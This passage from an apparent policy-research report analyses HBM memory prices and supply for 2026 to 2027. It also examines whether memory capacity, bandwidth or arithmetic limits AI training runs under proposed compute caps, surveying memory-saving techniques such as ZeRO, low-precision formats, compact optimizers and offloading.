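TrendForce expects the average contract price of HBM to rise 121%, from $1.74 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.84 in 2027. A 36 GB stack holds 288 gigabits, so it would cost about $500 in 2026 and $1,110 in 2027 at these averages. Hart, citing the Korea Economic Daily, puts the price of an HBM4 stack at about $600 in 2026 and $1,300 in 2027. At Hart's prices, the memory in an accelerator with eight such stacks, like Nvidia's Rubin, would go from about $4,800 to $10,400.

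At a memory industry trade show in August 2026, the investment bank Cantor heard that SK Hynix had set the price of HBM4 at $32 per gigabyte for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD (Park, 2026, *They said HBM4 was going cheap*). The table converts these and other estimates to the price of a 36 GB stack.

| Product and year | Source of the estimate | Per gigabit | Per 36 GB stack |
|---|---|---|---|
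| HBM3E, 2026 | Dong | about $1.50 | $430 |
| HBM4, 2026 | Hart | $2.08 | $600 |
| HBM3E, 2027 | TrendForce | $2.30–2.50 | $660–720 |
| HBM4 from SK Hynix for Nvidia, 2027 | Cantor | $4.00 | $1,150 |
| HBM4 from SK Hynix for AMD, 2027 | Cantor | $5.00 | $1,440 |
| HBM4, 2027 | Hart | $4.51 | $1,300 |
| HBM4 offered by Samsung, 2027 | Dong | mid to high $4 range | about $1,300–1,400 |

Estimates for SK Hynix conflict. In October, two months after Cantor's visit to the trade show, Kwon reported that some of the company's HBM4 had started at a lower price and risen only to the low $3 range. Neither maker has published its prices.

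Kuai Keji's *Samsung quotes over three times the previous generation's price for HBM4* (2026) points out that TrendForce's average price doubles both because supply is short and because buyers are moving to HBM4, which costs more. Hart applies the 121% increase to HBM4 alone, which TrendForce did not do, although the resulting $1,300 agrees with Samsung's offers. For HBM3E, the figures in the table imply an increase of 53 to 67%.

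HBM4 is also much faster than HBM3E, so the price of bandwidth rises less than the price of capacity. An HBM3E stack in the B300 costs $430 and delivers about 0.97 TB per second, while an HBM4 stack in Rubin costs $1,300 and delivers 2.4 TB per second. The price of a terabyte per second of bandwidth therefore rises by about a fifth, from about $445 in 2026 to $540 in 2027, while the price of a gigabyte of capacity triples. This hurts developers who need bandwidth far less than those who need room for a large model.

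Samsung justifies its price by speed, saying its HBM4 runs reliably at 11.7 gigabits per second on each wire and can reach 13. Rubin runs its memory at only about 9.4, so part of the premium probably reflects the shortage.

The makers have now sold most or all of their 2027 output. On October 28, SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, told investors that the company had agreed volumes and prices with its main customers (Park, 2026, *SK Hynix: HBM prices and volumes agreed for next year*). The next day, Samsung said that it had sold all its HBM for 2027 at its target prices and that customers kept asking for more. Micron has agreements for most of its 2027 output, at significantly higher prices than in 2026.

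### Why HBM prices follow ordinary DRAM

HBM has become more expensive largely because its makers could earn more by using the same wafers for other kinds of DRAM. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites Counterpoint's estimate that DRAM of all kinds sold for an average of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 20 to 30 cents once. DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion, although bits shipped rose only about 4% in the quarter.

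HBM's yearly contracts probably kept its price from rising as fast as ordinary DRAM's. HBM averages $1.74 per gigabit in 2026, slightly less than DRAM as a whole, even though it takes about three times as much wafer area per bit. A wafer of HBM therefore brings in less than a third as much revenue as a wafer of DRAM sold at the average price. The comparison is loose because the average includes some HBM, but it is consistent with Edaily's *HBM falls behind ordinary DRAM in profitability* (2026), which reports that ordinary DRAM now earns its makers more.

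To match ordinary DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit, HBM would have to sell for about $5.70 per gigabit, plus the extra cost of stacking and testing. Most of the HBM4 prices reported for 2027 are below that. SK Hynix expects its new contracts to narrow the profit gap between the two products but has not promised to close it. HBM prices could therefore rise again after 2027 even if stacks became no harder to build.

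If ordinary DRAM fell back to 30 cents per gigabit, a maker would need only about 90 cents per gigabit, plus the cost of stacking, to prefer making HBM. HBM is difficult to make, so it will still cost several times as much as ordinary DRAM in the long run, but its price can fall from today's level.

Ordinary DRAM was still getting more expensive at the end of 2026. On December 1, TrendForce predicted that contract prices would rise by 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter, or by 15 to 20% with HBM included. It expected a smaller increase than in the third quarter because phone and PC makers could not afford much more and because long-term agreements now capped the price of about half of all purchases.

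### Long-term supply agreements

Large AI companies and cloud providers have begun to reserve memory for three to five years at a time. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes the practice as a response to scarce supply and rising prices. Unlike the yearly HBM contracts, these agreements also cover ordinary DRAM and flash storage.

Samsung had signed five-year agreements with five data centre customers by July 2026, according to *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026). By the end of October it had agreements with ten large customers and was negotiating with another ten, including makers of phones, cars and network equipment. It aims to commit 60 to 70% of its 2030 capacity to such agreements. Li (2026), in *Samsung's HBM4 supply lock-in exposes limits of China's CXMT*, expects long-term contracts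 to cover about 80% of the memory Samsung plans to make in 2027.

Such contracts make the market riskier for buyers without them. Suppose a maker has committed 80% of its output and a factory fault cuts production by 5%. If the maker fills its contracts first, the supply left for other buyers falls by a quarter. The price ceilings have a similar effect, because they protect only the customers who signed. Other buyers, probably including a late entrant, have to pay the market price for the remaining supply.

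Some buyers are helping to pay for new supply. SK Hynix now includes deposits and similar guarantees in its agreements, so a customer who backs out loses money. Epoch AI mentions reports that large customers have offered to finance new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines, among the most expensive equipment in a chip factory. These commitments, prompted by the shortage, make manufacturers more willing to build and so may eventually help end it.

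### How long the shortage may last

The evidence of scarcity is signed contracts for 2027 but mostly forecasts for 2028. Counterpoint expects most of the major new factories to start production only in 2028, according to ifeng's *Global DRAM revenue surges 369% year on year* (2026). Samsung cites several market researchers in predicting tight supply that year, and adds that building and equipping a factory takes time even after a company decides to invest.

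Samsung also benefits when buyers expect a shortage, because they are then more likely to sign long contracts. Cantor's view comes from conversations with people in the memory industry, who have the same interest. Some of them told it that demand was growing 5 to 10 percentage points a year faster than supply and might do so for a long time. The memory companies' 2027 prices are more convincing evidence, because customers have agreed to pay them.

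Even a shortage that lasted until 2030 would cover only the first years of a cap, since *A Narrow Path* is a plan for 20 years. The forecasts also assume that AI companies will keep building larger data centres, which a cap on training might change.

Output is growing in the meantime. Samsung planned to increase its HBM capacity 50% by the end of 2026, and SK Hynix expects its newest factory, M15X in Cheongju, to reach full capacity by then.

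Accelerator designers are also finding ways to use less HBM per chip. Cantor heard that Nvidia would favour 8-layer stacks over 12-layer ones for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, so that it could still ship about 15 million GPUs. Cantor's contacts attributed the change to the HBM shortage, though some investors had taken it as a sign of weak demand. The dies in two 12-layer stacks are enough for three 8-layer stacks, but the 8-layer stacks cost somewhat more per gigabit because every stack needs its own base die.

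An accelerator with the shorter stacks has a third less memory capacity. Its bandwidth is the same if each data wire runs at the same speed, because the number of wires does not depend on the number of layers. A training program that fits into the smaller memory runs just as fast.

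## The view that training below a cap is limited by arithmetic

Memory accounts for most of an accelerator's component cost, but a training run may leave much of that memory empty. Scher and colleagues measure chips by operations per second, with the H100 as the unit. They write in the notes to their draft treaty that other properties, such as HBM, matter less. They don't give a calculation, but one based on public numbers supports this claim for an ordinary run lasting a few months.

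The draft treaty does count memory in one place. It requires monitoring of any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more memory than their combined 1,280 GB. The memory limit is meant to stop developers from spreading a forbidden run over many small groups of chips.

### How much memory a capped run needs

For a model that uses all its parameters for every token, the usual estimate of training compute is

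FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The chips then work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes four more operations. Developers must also decide how to divide the compute between a larger model and more data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, use 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio from 2022 research on how to get the best model from a fixed amount of compute. Under that rule,

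parameters = √(FLOP ÷ 120).

A 10^24 FLOP run therefore trains a model with about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens.

Each parameter takes up much more memory during training than the two bytes it needs in a finished model. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing training memory, counts 16 bytes per parameter for Adam, a standard method of updating parameters. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemizes them:

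- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, also called a weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next change
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, which keeps training stable
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps of past gradients.

The last two items are the optimizer state. For 91 billion parameters, the total is about 1.5 TB, which would fit on 19 H100s.

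But 19 H100s would need more than four years to do the arithmetic. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs 396 trillion FLOP/s, or 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 325 H100s, which together have 26 TB of memory, 18 times what the weights, gradients and optimizer state take up. The table shows the same calculation for higher caps and for the B300, which has 288 GB of memory and performs 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

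| | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 91 billion | 289 billion | 2.9 trillion |
| Training tokens | 1.8 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 58 trillion |
| Weights, gradients and optimizer state | 1.5 TB | 4.6 TB | 46 TB |
| H100s needed to finish in 90 days | 325 | 3,250 | 325,000 |
| Memory on those H100s | 26 TB | 260 TB | 26,000 TB |
| Memory available ÷ memory needed | 18 | 56 | 560 |
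| B300s needed to finish in 90 days | 143 | 1,430 | 143,000 |
| Memory on those B300s | 41 TB | 410 TB | 41,000 TB |
| Memory available ÷ memory needed | 28 | 89 | 890 |

Spare memory capacity grows with the cap because a larger run divides its extra compute between parameters and tokens, and only the parameters occupy memory throughout the run. The memory needed therefore rises with the square root of compute, while the number of chips, and so the memory available, rises in proportion to compute. If the cap is a thousand times higher, the run needs about 32 times as much memory but has a thousand times as much.

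Other reasonable assumptions change the ratios but don't reverse them. A developer who doubled the chips' speed by using 8-bit arithmetic would need half as many H100s for a 10^24 run, and these would still have nine times the memory needed. Many developers train smaller models on more data because small models are cheaper to run after training. A model with half as many parameters could be trained on 80 tokens per parameter under the same cap, and would need half the memory.

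Faster chips will reduce the margin if their memory doesn't grow as fast, because a run will then need fewer chips. At the rates Epoch AI measured in 2023, arithmetic speed per byte of memory capacity doubles about every five and a half years. At that pace, the 18-fold margin at 10^24 would last about 22 years, and the margin at 10^27 would last nearly 50. Recent chips, however, have gained memory faster than speed. The B300 has 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit speed but 3.6 times its memory.

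A cluster can have plenty of total memory while each chip is fairly full, because developers usually keep several copies of the model, each processing different data. Suppose that every group of 16 H100s holds a full copy of the weights and gradients, and that all the chips share a single copy of the optimizer state. Each chip then uses about 26 GB for the 91-billion-parameter model and has 54 GB left, most of which goes to activations.

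### Activations

Activations are the intermediate results that each layer of a model produces for each token. Training uses them again in the backward pass, so the chips must store or recompute them. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) calls activations the critical bottleneck in training larger models.

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives formulas for the number of bytes per layer. In these formulas, s is the length of a text sequence in tokens, b is the number of sequences, h is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) and a is the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate tokens to each other. The last column applies the formulas to one sequence of 4,096 tokens in a model of about 91 billion parameters, with 72 layers, a width of 10,240 and 80 heads.

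| What the chips store | Bytes per layer | Whole model, one sequence |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | sbh × (34 + 5as/h) | 586 GB |
| All except the large tables inside attention | sbh × 34 | 103 GB |
| Only the input to each layer | sbh × 2 | 6 GB |

A group of 16 H100s has about 860 GB left after storing the weights, gradients and optimizer state. That is enough to store all the activations for only one sequence, or for eight if the chips recompute the attention tables instead of storing them. The group doesn't need to hold more at once, because the chips can process a few sequences, add their gradients to a running total, clear the activations and repeat before updating the model. Activations therefore limit how many sequences a chip can process together but don't add much to the minimum memory for a run.

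Recomputing the attention tables takes little arithmetic. Recomputing everything doubles the time for the forward pass and so raises total arithmetic by about a third, from six to eight operations per parameter per token. This matters more than usual under a cap, because the draft treaty counts the operations that chips actually perform, which would probably include repeated ones. A developer who recomputed everything would use a quarter of the permitted FLOP on repeated operations and end up with a worse model.

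### How often training has to wait for HBM

Training has a high arithmetic intensity because the chips apply each weight to thousands of tokens at a time. For a multiplication of two 16-bit matrices, with ideal caching, the number of FLOP per byte is

1 ÷ (1/tokens + 1/inputs + 1/outputs).

One of the larger matrices in the example model has 10,240 inputs and 40,960 outputs. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the multiplication performs about 2,730 FLOP per byte of memory traffic. The H100's ridge point is 295 FLOP per byte, so the arithmetic takes about nine times as long as the memory traffic. If eight chips each compute an eighth of the outputs, the FLOP per byte fall to about 1,860, which is still about six times the ridge point.

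Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a square matrix multiplication keeps an H100 busy only if each side is at least about 896 numbers long. They also consider the running total of gradients, which a chip must read from HBM and write back for every group of tokens it processes. By their calculation, an H100 needs groups of at least 591 tokens to keep this traffic from slowing it down, and a single 4,096-token sequence is about seven times that length.

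Memory bandwidth does limit some steps of training, most clearly the optimizer update. For each parameter, the chip reads 14 bytes, writes 14, and performs perhaps a dozen operations, which is less than one FLOP per byte. But the update happens only once per batch. In a 10^24 FLOP run with batches of 4 million tokens, 325 H100s take about 17 seconds to do the main arithmetic for each batch. If they share the update evenly, each moves about 8 GB to and from its memory, which takes 2.3 milliseconds.

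Every layer also includes other memory-limited steps, such as normalization, which rescales the activations, and activation functions, which apply a simple formula to each number. These steps do only a few operations per byte. Their work grows with the width of the model, while the work of the matrix multiplications grows with the square of the width, so they take a smaller share of the time in larger models. Programmers can also often merge them with a matrix multiplication so that the data stay on the chip. In the example model, writing all the activations except the attention tables to HBM once and reading them back once would take about 3% as long as the arithmetic at full speed, though real programs move some of the data more often.

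At the growth rates discussed earlier, the ninefold margin in the large multiplications would last roughly 7 to 17 years. A developer could extend it by processing more tokens at a time, as long as the activations fit in memory.

### When links between chips become the limit

A developer can finish a larger run in the same time by adding chips, but each chip then gets a smaller piece of the work. Smaller pieces need more communication for each operation, so at some scale the chips wait for each other. Making the batch larger helps only up to what researchers call the critical batch size, beyond which additional examples barely improve each update.

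Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a mathematical model to find where this happens. For a training run of a given size, their program searches through the ways of dividing the data, the layers and the individual matrices among the chips, and picks the fastest. The model accounts for delays as well as bandwidth, both inside the chips and between them. It assumes a cluster of standard servers with eight H100s each. Chips within a server communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, and the servers communicate with each other over a slower network, InfiniBand.

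In a three-month run of up to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, utilization stays above 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the limit is 7 × 10^28 FLOP. The highest proposed cap, 10^27 FLOP, is 20 times lower than the first limit, and MIRI's cap is 20,000 times lower. Even with Nvidia's V100, a chip two generations older than the H100, the limit is 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2 × 10^27 for mixture-of-experts models. Somewhere above 10^31 FLOP, delays make a three-month run impossible with any number of H100s.

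The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model gets 20 training tokens per parameter.
- The largest useful batch for a dense model is about 4 million tokens at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and grows with the sixth root of training compute.
- Chips and servers never fail.
- The cluster has enough memory to store all activations.
- Most communication happens while the chips are computing.
- The arithmetic and data traffic of attention are small enough to ignore.

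Most of these make the limit too high, but the batch size assumption may make it too low. If the useful batch grows with the cube root of compute, as DeepSeek's researchers have found, the limit rises to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their simpler formulas, which give similar results, could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. A limit 100 times lower, at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would slow a run at the 10^27 cap but not runs at the two lower caps.

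Future chips could also change the result. When bandwidth is the constraint, the formulas imply that the limit is proportional to

link speed⁴ × memory bandwidth² ÷ arithmetic speed⁴.

Doubling the speed of arithmetic alone would lower the limit 16-fold, to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, barely above the highest cap. Doubling all three speeds would raise it fourfold. The argument that arithmetic limits capped training is thus much safer for a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 than for 10^27, where it depends on links continuing to improve. Lower utilization would not make a 10^27 FLOP run more expensive than it is today, but the developer would benefit less from the faster arithmetic.

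### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, is a useful check because the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on chips with deliberately slow links and published the details. It used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia cut the H800's NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB per second to comply with regulations.

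According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. Training on the main text data took 2.664 million of those hours, or about 54 days. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use, the six-operations rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above MIRI's cap but below the others. At the same speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 810,000 chip-hours. The 325 H100s in the sizing table use about 700,000, so the table is realistic but slightly optimistic.

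The cluster had enough total memory. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) lists the H800 with 80 GB of memory, which gives the cluster 164 TB. At 16 bytes per parameter, the weights, gradients and optimizer state would take up 10.7 TB, a fifteenth of that.

Yet DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to save memory. They recomputed some activations, stored others in 8-bit format, and kept an averaged copy of the model in the servers' ordinary memory. They probably did this because of how they divided the model. They split its 61 layers among 16 groups of chips and passed pieces of each batch from one group to the next. With this arrangement, a chip must store activations for up to 17 pieces at a time. If each piece is one sequence of 4,096 tokens, the formula for ordinary models gives about 68 GB of activations per chip, not counting weights. Saving memory also let DeepSeek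 avoid splitting individual matrices among chips, which would have put more load on the slow NVLink connections.

The links between chips came closer to limiting the run than memory did. For each token, the model selects a few blocks of parameters, called experts. These sat on chips in different servers, so tokens had to be sent between servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the ratio of computation to communication at about one to one, so the run could have taken almost twice as long if the chips had done the two in turn. DeepSeek wrote a schedule that overlaps them and restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. Because the links were slow, 20 of each chip's 132 processors, about 15%, still had to manage the traffic.

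The measured utilization was 39 to 44%, depending on how one counts attention operations. Zhao and colleagues calculated this against the H800's 16-bit peak, although most of the matrix multiplications ran in 8-bit format, which is twice as fast in theory. Utilization was only about 20% when measured against the 8-bit peak. Each training step took 19.9 seconds, of which the chips spent 2.1 seconds waiting for their turn in the pipeline and 0.3 seconds on the optimizer update.

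These timings don't isolate the time chips spent waiting for HBM, so memory bandwidth may explain part of the low utilization. DeepSeek's engineers report that, to convert activations to 8-bit format, an H800 reads them from HBM, writes the converted numbers back and then reads them again for the multiplication. They asked chip makers to combine these steps. The run is therefore good evidence that training at this scale is possible with slow links and 80 GB per chip, but weaker evidence that arithmetic alone set its speed.

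Zhao and colleagues themselves consider memory a serious bottleneck. They write that models' demand for memory grows by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50%. But their main examples are about running finished models.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The sizing table assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model stores all its parameters but uses only some of them for each token, so it needs more memory for the same FLOP. The amount of extra memory depends on how much data the model is trained on.

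DeepSeek-V3 stores 18 times as many parameters as it uses for each token. A model with the same ratio at the 10^24 cap, trained on 20 tokens per stored parameter, would have about 390 billion parameters and use 21 billion of them for each token. This case is realistic, since DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per stored parameter. The model's weights, gradients and optimizer state would take up 6.2 TB, four times as much as the dense model's. That is still only a quarter of the memory on 325 H100s. If the developer instead trained on 20 tokens per parameter in use, the model would have 1.65 trillion parameters and need 26 TB, which is all the memory on the 325 H100s, so the developer would have to buy chips for their memory.

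Experts also reduce arithmetic intensity, because each one processes only some of the tokens. DeepSeek-V3 selects 8 of 256 experts in a layer, so an average expert receives one token in 32. To give every expert 591 tokens, the chips must process about 19,000 together. DeepSeek did this by spreading each layer's experts over 64 chips and pooling those chips' tokens. If each chip contributes 4,096 tokens, an expert receives about 8,200, and its matrix multiplications perform more than 1,300 FLOP per byte in 16-bit format. Pooling keeps HBM traffic low, but it caused the heavy load on the links.

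### Long contexts

Long text sequences need much more memory for activations. In the 91-billion-parameter example, a single sequence of 131,072 tokens takes up 3.3 TB, the entire memory of 41 H100s, even if the chips recompute the attention tables instead of storing them. Storing the tables would raise the total to about 500 TB, because their size grows with the square of the sequence length.

Developers avoid most of the added burden of long sequences by using them only near the end of training. DeepSeek trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens until the last stage, then extended them to 32,000 and finally to 128,000. The two extensions used less than 1% as many tokens as the main run but about 4% of all chip-hours. Each token therefore took about five times as much chip time as in the main run, partly because attention needs more arithmetic in long sequences. A developer training under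 a cap could do the same, unless it wanted long sequences throughout. Reinforcement learning, in which the model also generates text during training, adds a separate demand for memory bandwidth.

### Very few chips

The large margins in the table come from having enough chips to finish in 90 days. A developer who can wait a year needs only about 80 H100s for a 10^24 FLOP run, and their memory is 4.4 times what the weights, gradients and optimizer state require. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, hold 1.28 TB, which is less than the 1.46 TB the model needs before counting activations.

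Moving data out of HBM can also speed up small runs. *HyperOffload* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 with a small batch of 16 sequences and found that using the host computer's memory as an extension of HBM shortened each training step by 2 to 12.3%. In that setup, a shortage of accelerator memory had been slowing training by at least that much.

The 16-chip developer could avoid the memory shortage by training a smaller model on more data. The weights, gradients and optimizer state of a 50-billion-parameter model fit in 0.8 TB, and the run can use 3.3 trillion tokens before it reaches the cap. But the arithmetic would still take the two years that Scher and colleagues estimate.

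## The view that engineers can train with less or cheaper memory

A developer who runs short of HBM can write a training program that uses less memory or buy chips with another kind of memory. Engineers have many ways to reduce memory use, because models have long been too large for the chips available to train them. Most of these methods have drawbacks, such as more traffic between chips, slightly worse training or extra arithmetic. Extra arithmetic is the most awkward of these under a compute cap, because the cap limits how much arithmetic a developer can do.

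### Splitting the training state across chips

In the simplest form of parallel training, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different data. A cluster of 325 chips would then hold 325 identical copies of the optimizer state. ZeRO, the 2019 method, removes the duplicates by having each chip store and update only its own share of the optimizer state, then send the new weights to the others. Developers can split the gradients in the same way. They can also split the weights, in which case each chip collects a layer's weights just before it needs them. Splitting the optimizer state and gradients adds no traffic between chips, but splitting the weights as well increases traffic by about 50%.

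The 91-billion-parameter model in a 10^24 FLOP run needs 1.46 TB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state. No single chip could hold all of that, but if 325 H100s split it using ZeRO, each holds only 4.5 GB. ZeRO therefore makes a large model fit on a cluster without reducing the total memory the cluster needs.

Activations then take up most of the space. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, lists the memory needed to train DeepSeek-V3 in 16-bit format on 256 GPUs. Each GPU needs 36 GB for weights and gradients, 32 GB for optimizer state and 131 GB for activations. The total of almost 200 GB is two and a half times an H100's memory.

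Some of the remedies involve no trade-off. A mixture-of-experts layer normally multiplies each expert's output by a routing weight, so the chips must keep that output for the backward pass. Applying the weight one step earlier, inside the expert, gives a mathematically identical result and lets the chips discard the output, which saves 26 GB per GPU.

### Training in 8-bit and 4-bit formats

Smaller number formats save memory and speed up arithmetic. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent only 15 values, from −6 to 6, so each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that fits this range to the data. To train with such coarse numbers, engineers round gradients up or down at random, so that the errors cancel out on average. They also mix the numbers within a block so that one extreme value does not make the scale too coarse for the rest, and they keep the most sensitive layers in 16-bit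 format.

Nvidia has now used 4-bit training above the lowest proposed cap. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model trained in 4-bit on 10 trillion tokens had a slightly higher loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) than an 8-bit version, but did about as well on most tasks. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model that uses 12 billion parameters per token and was trained on 25 trillion tokens, or about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses 55 billion parameters per token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, or 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

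Nvidia's engineers tested how much 4-bit training reduced the largest model's quality. They copied the model at three points during training, continued each copy in 16-bit format for 74 billion tokens, and compared it with the 4-bit original. The original's loss was less than 0.4% higher on average. This test probably understates the drop in quality a little, because the copies had already trained on trillions of tokens in 4-bit format.

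The method is still easy to get wrong. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several recipes on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. With every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in 4-bit format, training went well for 300 billion tokens and then failed. When the last 15% of the layers were in 16-bit format instead, training ran to a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% above that of a full 16-bit run. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

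These formats save less memory than their bit widths suggest. They shrink the inputs that each layer keeps for the backward pass by half in 8-bit format and by three-quarters in 4-bit, but many other activations need more precision. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, 8-bit storage saves only about 16 of the 131 GB. The optimizer also needs precise weights and averages, which make up most of the 1.46 TB.

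Low precision does not allow more operations under the cap either, because a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. It does save chip time. A B300 does 4-bit arithmetic six times as fast as 16-bit, so at the same utilization about 24 of them could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in 90 days, instead of 143. Those 24 chips have 6.9 TB of memory, less than five times what the weights, gradients and optimizer state need. Using fewer chips thus removes much of the spare memory that made capacity seem unimportant, and makes it more useful to shrink the optimizer state.

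### Optimizers that keep less state

8-bit Adam stores each of Adam's two running averages in one byte instead of four. It divides the averages into blocks of 2,048 values, records the largest absolute value in each block, and stores the others relative to it (*Gefen*, 2026). The averages shrink from 8 bytes per parameter to 2, and the whole training state from 16 to 10.

*FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduced the total to 7 bytes. The usual 2-byte weight repeats information in the precise 4-byte copy, so the method replaces that copy with a 1-byte correction. The weight and correction together are about as precise as a 24-bit number. The gradient takes 2 bytes and each running average takes 1. Before rounding the averages, the program applies a simple function that spreads them more evenly over the 256 available levels. Without this step, a small language model's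 training diverged.

A 124-million-parameter model of the same kind reached a loss of 3.265 with it and 3.263 without it. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 113 GiB of memory instead of 175. Training was no slower, and accuracy was the same within the margin of error. These tests are much smaller than Nvidia's 4-bit runs, and Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues warn that other models may be more sensitive to rounding.

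A variant saves 2 more bytes by updating each weight as soon as its gradient is ready and then deleting the gradient. Large runs usually can't use it because they add up gradients over several groups of tokens before each update to save activation memory, so 7 bytes is the more realistic figure.

Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps only one running average. Before applying an update, it adjusts the whole matrix of changes so that no single direction dominates. This adjustment takes about 1% of the total arithmetic for the 91-billion-parameter model with batches of 4 million tokens. Muon has worked in training runs larger than MIRI's cap allows. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

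The saving can determine whether a model fits on one server. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes further training of a model with 129 billion parameters on a server with eight B200s and about 1,940 GiB of ordinary memory. If the server stores weights, gradients and averages as 4-byte numbers, Adam needs about 1,920 GiB and Muon about 1,440 GiB. The model also has a 95 GiB lookup table, so the total fits in ordinary memory only with Muon.

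Low-rank methods such as GaLore compress the gradients before passing them to the optimizer. They project each gradient matrix onto a few hundred or a thousand directions that capture most of its content, and keep Adam's averages only for those directions. For a matrix of 10,240 by 40,960 numbers and 1,024 directions, the averages and the projection take up 11% of the space that Adam's averages usually need. GaLore's developers trained models of up to 7 billion parameters this way. Each update leaves out any part of the gradient outside the chosen directions, so the program must recalculate the directions from time to time.

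### Moving state to server memory

Every accelerator sits in a server that has its own processor (CPU) and ordinary DRAM. Chips use the optimizer state only once per batch, so it can wait in this slower memory. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes how the best-known method, ZeRO-Offload, does this:

1. The CPU copies the latest weights to the accelerator.
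2. The accelerator runs the forward and backward passes and sends each gradient to server memory as soon as it is ready.
3. The CPU updates the weights there, using the optimizer state, which never leaves server memory.

For a 10^24 FLOP run, offloading the optimizer state would move 1.1 of the 1.46 TB out of HBM. The 325 H100s sit in 41 servers, so each server would hold 27 GB of optimizer state, and its CPU would read and write about 62 GB for each update. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a server memory bandwidth of 200 GB per second, at which this would take 0.3 seconds. The arithmetic for each batch takes 17 seconds, so offloading would slow the run by less than 2%, even if the accelerators sat idle during the update.

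The table applies these methods to the same model.

| Method | Bytes per parameter in HBM | HBM needed | Server memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Adam | 16 | 1.46 TB | none |
| Muon | 12 | 1.10 TB | none |
| 8-bit Adam | 10 | 0.91 TB | none |
| FlashOptim | 7 | 0.64 TB | none |
| Adam with optimizer state offloaded | 4 | 0.37 TB | 1.10 TB |
| FlashOptim with optimizer state offloaded | 4 | 0.37 TB | 0.27 TB |

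With FlashOptim alone, the model fits on the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, with half of their memory left for activations. This doesn't help a developer limited to those chips much, because the computation would still take about five years at the H100 speed assumed here, or two years with 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization.

Yuan and colleagues moved everything except the activations to server memory. Their program, MegaTrain, streams the weights to the accelerator one layer at a time, sends the gradients back, and fetches the next layer while the current one is computing. With one H200 and 1.5 TB of server memory, they trained models of up to 120 billion parameters. On a GH200, which has a faster link to server memory, MegaTrain sustained more than 250 trillion FLOP/s on a 32-billion-parameter model. That is fast for a single accelerator, but at that speed a 10^24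 FLOP run would take about 127 years. Yuan and colleagues intended MegaTrain for fine-tuning, which takes far less compute.

Streaming keeps an accelerator busy only if the accelerator processes enough tokens per layer to cover the transfer time. An H100 at 40% utilization, with a current server link of 64 GB per second in each direction, needs about 6,200 tokens. In the 325-chip run, each chip gets 12,300 tokens per batch, so it could stream the whole model if the eight chips in a server shared what they read. But MegaTrain also recomputes activations, which adds operations.

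*OOM* (2026) shows how quickly the software is improving. Its system trains a 122-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on four H100s, and runs on average 1.58 times as fast as a standard offloading program. On four RTX 4090s, gaming cards with much less memory, it is 4.08 times as fast.

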